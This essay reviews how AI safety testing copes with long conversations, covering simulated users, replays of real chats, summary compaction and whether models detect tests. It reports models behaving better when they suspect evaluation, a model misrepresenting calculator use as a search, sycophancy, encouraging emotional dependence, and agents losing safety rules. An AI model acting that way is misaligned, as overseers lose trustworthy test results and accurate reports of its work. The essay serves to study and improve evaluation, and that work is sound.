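Simulated users let researchers repeat a conversation without putting anyone at risk. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a conversation with a simulated user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. They assessed the models' replies with no earlier conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Testing at three points makes this design unusually useful for studying the effect of conversation history, but all the tests used the same simulated conversation.

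*SimAI* (2026) extended the approach to 42 simulated users and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It found failures similar to those that appeared when experts played the user. According to the paper, researchers still need to check whether the results hold for real people.

Other simulations vary the user instead of the history. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gave each of 30 invented characters two 16-turn conversations with the same opening. The character became distressed in both but held a delusional belief in only one. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the delusion, not of the earlier turns. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built its simulated users from people's Reddit posts and had them talk to GPT-5 and two open models for 34 turns. These users react to each reply, so the conversations can develop as real ones do, but the users' later messages differ between models.

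Most of these tests reach the model through an API, without the rest of the commercial product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit, notes that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people actually use. It ran 56 conversations of 20 turns to compare the API and the chat interface directly.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how a model replies at several points in real conversations of this kind when given the full history, a summary of it, or no history. A researcher could do this by taking the user's messages at, say, positions 20, 100 and 400 in a log and having the original model generate many replies to each message under each condition.

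Comparing the three positions would show whether the effect of the history, beyond what the summary explains, grew during the conversation. Users who left early could not distort the result, because each comparison would be within one conversation.

The cost would be modest. The 28 GPT-5.4 runs in *DelusionEval*, with 452 million input tokens, cost $1,854 including scoring. Getting access to the conversations and models is harder. Moore, Mock and colleagues did not release their longer histories because they could not reliably remove personal details from so much text. Outside researchers also often lack the complete context and the exact model version, which the companies are more likely to have.

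## What this means for safety testing

Companies that release chat models already run some safety tests with a conversation history, and a model's score can depend heavily on the kind of test. In a December 2025 post on user well-being, Anthropic reported three tests of how its Claude models respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm. The first used single messages that Anthropic wrote, and the second used multi-turn conversations. For the third, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models, which users had shared through a feedback button, and had a newer model continue them from the middle. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

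| Model | Single message with clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

A tester who used only single messages would have concluded that the three models were about equally safe. But the lower scores on the multi-turn test do not isolate the effect of conversation history, because the tests also differ in difficulty. The multi-turn test checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing, and a model has little chance to show this in a single reply. Anthropic did not report how the models answered the last message of each real conversation without the earlier messages.

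Results differed even more between the tests for sycophancy. When another model played the user for dozens of exchanges, all three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. When they continued older real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic thinks it had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes more than users would like. The low percentages are hard to interpret, though, because Anthropic did not select the conversations for sycophantic replies, so some may have needed no correction.

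More recent results also differ between short and long tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless replies to single messages slightly less often than Opus 5 did. In conversations of several turns, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than recent models on single harmful requests, but about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. A change in one kind of score therefore doesn't predict a change in the other.

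Some outside evaluations test a model's abilities, and a good result on them would not show whether the model keeps to a user's restrictions late in a conversation. For example, before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, used the API and information from Anthropic to assess whether the model could automate AI research.

Short tests can miss unwanted behaviour, as OpenAI described in July 2026. During limited internal use of a new model that works alone for long periods, the company saw behaviour that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends that tests match "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. It trained the new model to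 remember them better and reports that the model then stayed within bounds for longer, but gives no figures.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The article does not specify a conversation length, so providers have to test long conversations only if experts come to regard such tests as part of the state of the art.

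### Replaying real conversations in a new model

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI builds some of its tests from real conversations. The company samples a user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps the conversation up to that point and replaces the old model's reply with one from the unreleased model. A grading model then checks the new reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI uses the rate of each behaviour in these replies to forecast its rate after release, and can later compare the two.

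*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least that factor, replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it 7 times.

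For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Another large prediction error is more relevant to long conversations. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 32.1. Dependence may develop over many turns as a user and a chatbot respond to each other, and a replay that regenerates a single reply cannot capture this process. Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation, and most of their largest errors came from technical differences between the replay system and the real product.

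In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. This suggests that inventing what the user would say next adds little to forecasts of average rates. Each replay already contained the conversation up to the sampled message, so the result doesn't suggest that testers can leave out what the user has already said.

Researchers outside the company can use the same method with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this as a way to support independent evaluation. Forecasts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Replaying WildChat conversations also identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

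Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step may depend on files and online services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They checked the realism by showing a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only versions of the services.

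### Histories that another model wrote

A new model has no real conversations of its own before release, so replays have to use an older model's. Anthropic compares continuing such a conversation to "steering a ship that's already moving", because the model treats the older replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The company therefore describes the test as a measure of how well a model recovers from earlier mistakes. Opus 4.5 scored 91% on conversations about self-harm, which means it usually recovered from an older model's mistakes. The remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often its own conversations on the subject would go wrong.

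Testing a new model on a conversation history from another model can make the new model look worse than it is, since it might never have written the replies that led the conversation astray. It can also make the new model look better than it is. If the new model tends to flatter users from the first turn, a history from a more reserved predecessor will not contain that flattery, and the replay will not show what it would have led to.

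Williams and colleagues measured the size of this problem for one pair of models. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4 itself, and compared how often it misbehaved in each set. Across the 20 behaviours, the two rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. A behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies could appear in the replays at a rate anywhere from 4 to 25 per 100,000. The older model's replies may not account for all of the difference, because the two sets of conversations also came from different weeks.

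That is a fairly small error for a forecast of rare behaviour, but the estimate comes from two closely related models and ordinary traffic. The effect could be much larger in the few conversations that have already gone badly wrong. In the simulated investment fund, for example, some agents that never strayed from their goal in their own sessions did stray when they continued from a weaker model's history.

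A tester can check for the problem by having the new model rewrite the assistant's earlier replies in order, with the user's messages unchanged, before it answers the user's final message. Some of the user's messages will not fit the new replies. But if the model behaves about the same with the original replies as with its own, the borrowed replies probably matter little.

### Whether the model suspects a test

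A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it would with real users. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this suspicion had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Replaying real conversations may reduce the problem because they look like ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about oversight.

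| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes. The replays raised about as little suspicion as real conversations, but the model recognised nearly all the traditional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

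In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had written, so the result does not show whether a model would detect replies written by a different model or edited by a researcher. A model can detect crude edits, as when GPT-5.2 apologised for unrelated text that researchers had inserted into its earlier turns.

Suspicion is also common in tests that use simulated users. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1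 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, nobody can correct the safety results for the effect of suspicion. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes, and that harmful behaviour limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

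A model's reaction to apparent tests can also distort a comparison between a transcript and its summary. A real transcript may look like ordinary use, while a summary pasted into an otherwise empty chat may look like a test. If the model refuses more often after the summary only because it is more cautious in apparent tests, the tester may wrongly conclude that the summary left out something important. Putting the summary in the product's own compaction format makes this mistake less likely. The tester can also ask a separate copy of the model whether each context looks like a test, and distrust the comparison if the answers differ much.

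### How long to keep testing after a summary

A test of compaction has to continue for some time after the summary replaces the history, because the first reply may be fine even if the summary has lost something important. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using two open models, with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and counted the steps between a compaction and the first visible deviation caused by an error in the summary.

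In web browsing, 97% of these deviations appeared at the first step and all of them by the second. Programming errors took longer to appear, with 60% at the first step, 88% by the third and 96% by the sixth. A coding test that stopped after one step would have missed 40% of them. About 90% of the failures came from something the summary had left out, and most of the rest came from something it had added or changed.

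*Slipstream* also describes a tool of the same name that uses this pattern to catch bad summaries. While one process writes the summary, the agent keeps working from the full history. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for the steps it took in the meantime, and has it corrected if not. The tool raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. Without the judge, it saved time but was about as accurate as ordinary compaction, so the higher success rates came from checking the summaries.

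These results are about finishing tasks, and the loss of a safety rule can take longer to show. An agent that has lost the rule against emailing outsiders will behave normally until a task calls for such an email, which may be hundreds of steps away. The judge could miss the loss too, because it compares the summary with the facts and plans the agent used in the next few steps, and these would not include a rule that played no part in those steps.

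Safety testers should therefore decide when to stop based on what the agent has had a chance to do. Six steps after compaction would probably reveal most mistakes about the current task, at least for agents like these. Testing a restriction requires giving the agent a chance to break it within those steps. It is worth repeating the test after later compactions, which can remove more rules.

### Choosing a test

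The right test depends on what the tester wants to find out. The table gives five common cases with approximate costs. These assume invented but realistic sizes of 100,000 tokens for the transcript, 2,000 for the summary, and 1,000 for the output of each reply, including reasoning. Except in the last two rows, the tester runs each condition 200 times on one conversation. The costs use the Claude Fable 5.2 prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with no discount for repeated input.

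| Situation | Test | Runs | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule appears only in the conversation | Six agent steps with the full history, and six after compaction | 400 | 122 million | $1,100 |
| Pressure may have a lasting effect | The same request during the pressure, after the user withdraws it, and after an equally long history without pressure | 600 | 60 million | $500 |
| A user reports a harmful reply | Exact replay, then ten versions that each leave out a different tenth of the transcript | 2,200 | 200 million | $1,700 |
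| A developer wants to test with summaries instead of conversations | 200 different conversations, each once in full and once as a summary | 400 | 20 million | $180 |
| A developer wants to report results from short prompts | 200 different prompts of about 200 tokens | 200 | 40,000 | $8 |

If a rule appears only in the conversation, the tester needs results from both before and after compaction. If the model breaks the rule only after compaction, the rule was probably lost in the summary. Storing the rule separately can help with failures before or after compaction. The full-history runs account for nearly all of the cost because the agent rereads 100,000 tokens at every step.

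A test of whether pressure has a lasting effect has to measure the model's behaviour after the tester withdraws the pressure, because measurements taken only under pressure cannot show whether the model recovers. For refusals, the tester should use a new harmful request at that point, since repeating the old one would amount to reapplying the pressure.

The first step after an incident is to replay the exact conversation many times to measure how often the failure happens. If the model repeats the harmful reply in 60 of 200 replays, testers can leave out parts of the transcript to find which ones matter. If it repeats the reply in only 2, then 200 runs per version are too few to identify even a part that caused the whole problem. The replay has to use the context that the model had at the time, including any summary. For agents, a replay without failures does not prove that the original failure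 was a fluke. OpenAI notes that its replays of misbehaving agents may not repeat the same action, partly because it cannot reconstruct the environment perfectly.

Leaving out one part at a time can also miss causes of the failure. If two parts of the transcript are each enough to cause it, the failure will still occur when either one is removed, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Removing larger sections, such as the whole first half, helps to detect such cases.

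A developer who wants to replace conversations with summaries needs many different conversations rather than many runs of one. The computing costs $180, but obtaining 200 real conversations, with the users' permission and without their personal details, will usually cost far more.

Results from short prompts support claims only about short prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to 200 of them, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the test doesn't show how the model behaves 200 turns into a conversation. A developer who reports a multi-turn score should state how many turns the test had and whether compaction, memory and the product's system prompt were on, because these settings can matter a good deal. For example, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its product's system prompt improved the behaviour of Mythos 5.1.

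The costs in the table leave out grading. A judge model that reads only the final reply adds little to the cost, but one that reads the entire transcript would roughly double it.

### The case against testing everything at length

Each long test costs as much as about 20 short ones. At the prices above, a reply after the full transcript costs about 84 cents and a reply to a short prompt about 4 cents, so $1,700 buys roughly 2,000 long tests or 40,000 short ones. If a failure happens once in 10,000 replies regardless of history, the short tests would produce about four failures and the long ones probably none. For the same money, long tests produce more failures only if the history makes the failure more than 20 times as common.

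Some long histories make failures so much more likely that adding them to a test is easily worth the expense. For example, hundreds of unsafe examples overcame Claude 2.0's refusals. Other histories have a much smaller effect. In the replays of chats with delusional users, 350 additional messages made GPT-5.4 only about 1.4 times as likely to fail to discourage self-harm. Adding those messages would be an expensive way to look for failures, but a company that wants to know how many of its users will receive such a reply can't ignore an increase of that size.

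Long tests are also harder to interpret because they often reuse a few transcripts or rely on simulated users. A score from 40 long conversations may be less informative than one from several thousand short prompts, even if each long conversation is more realistic.

There is also evidence that short contexts are often enough. About 25 steps of coding changed a model's manner as much as thousands did, attacks got as far on average with half their messages, and restoring a sentence or two to a summary often stopped agents from breaking rules. In each case, a tester who knew what to include could have used a much shorter context.

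It is hard to know what safety tests should include before anyone has looked at long conversations. OpenAI's tests for its long-running model were adequately designed for shorter tasks, but they missed behaviour that the company saw only once staff used the model. Short tests also cannot reveal a danger that depends on something the user said much earlier, such as a mention of suicide.

A reasonable compromise is to run short tests widely and replay a smaller random sample of long conversations, both with the full history and with the shorter context the tester would like to use. If the results agree closely enough for a given behaviour, the tester can rely on the shorter context for it and use the resources saved to test more widely. Where the results disagree, long tests are worth running. Testers have to repeat the comparison for each new model, because Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn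 results have changed differently from one release to the next.
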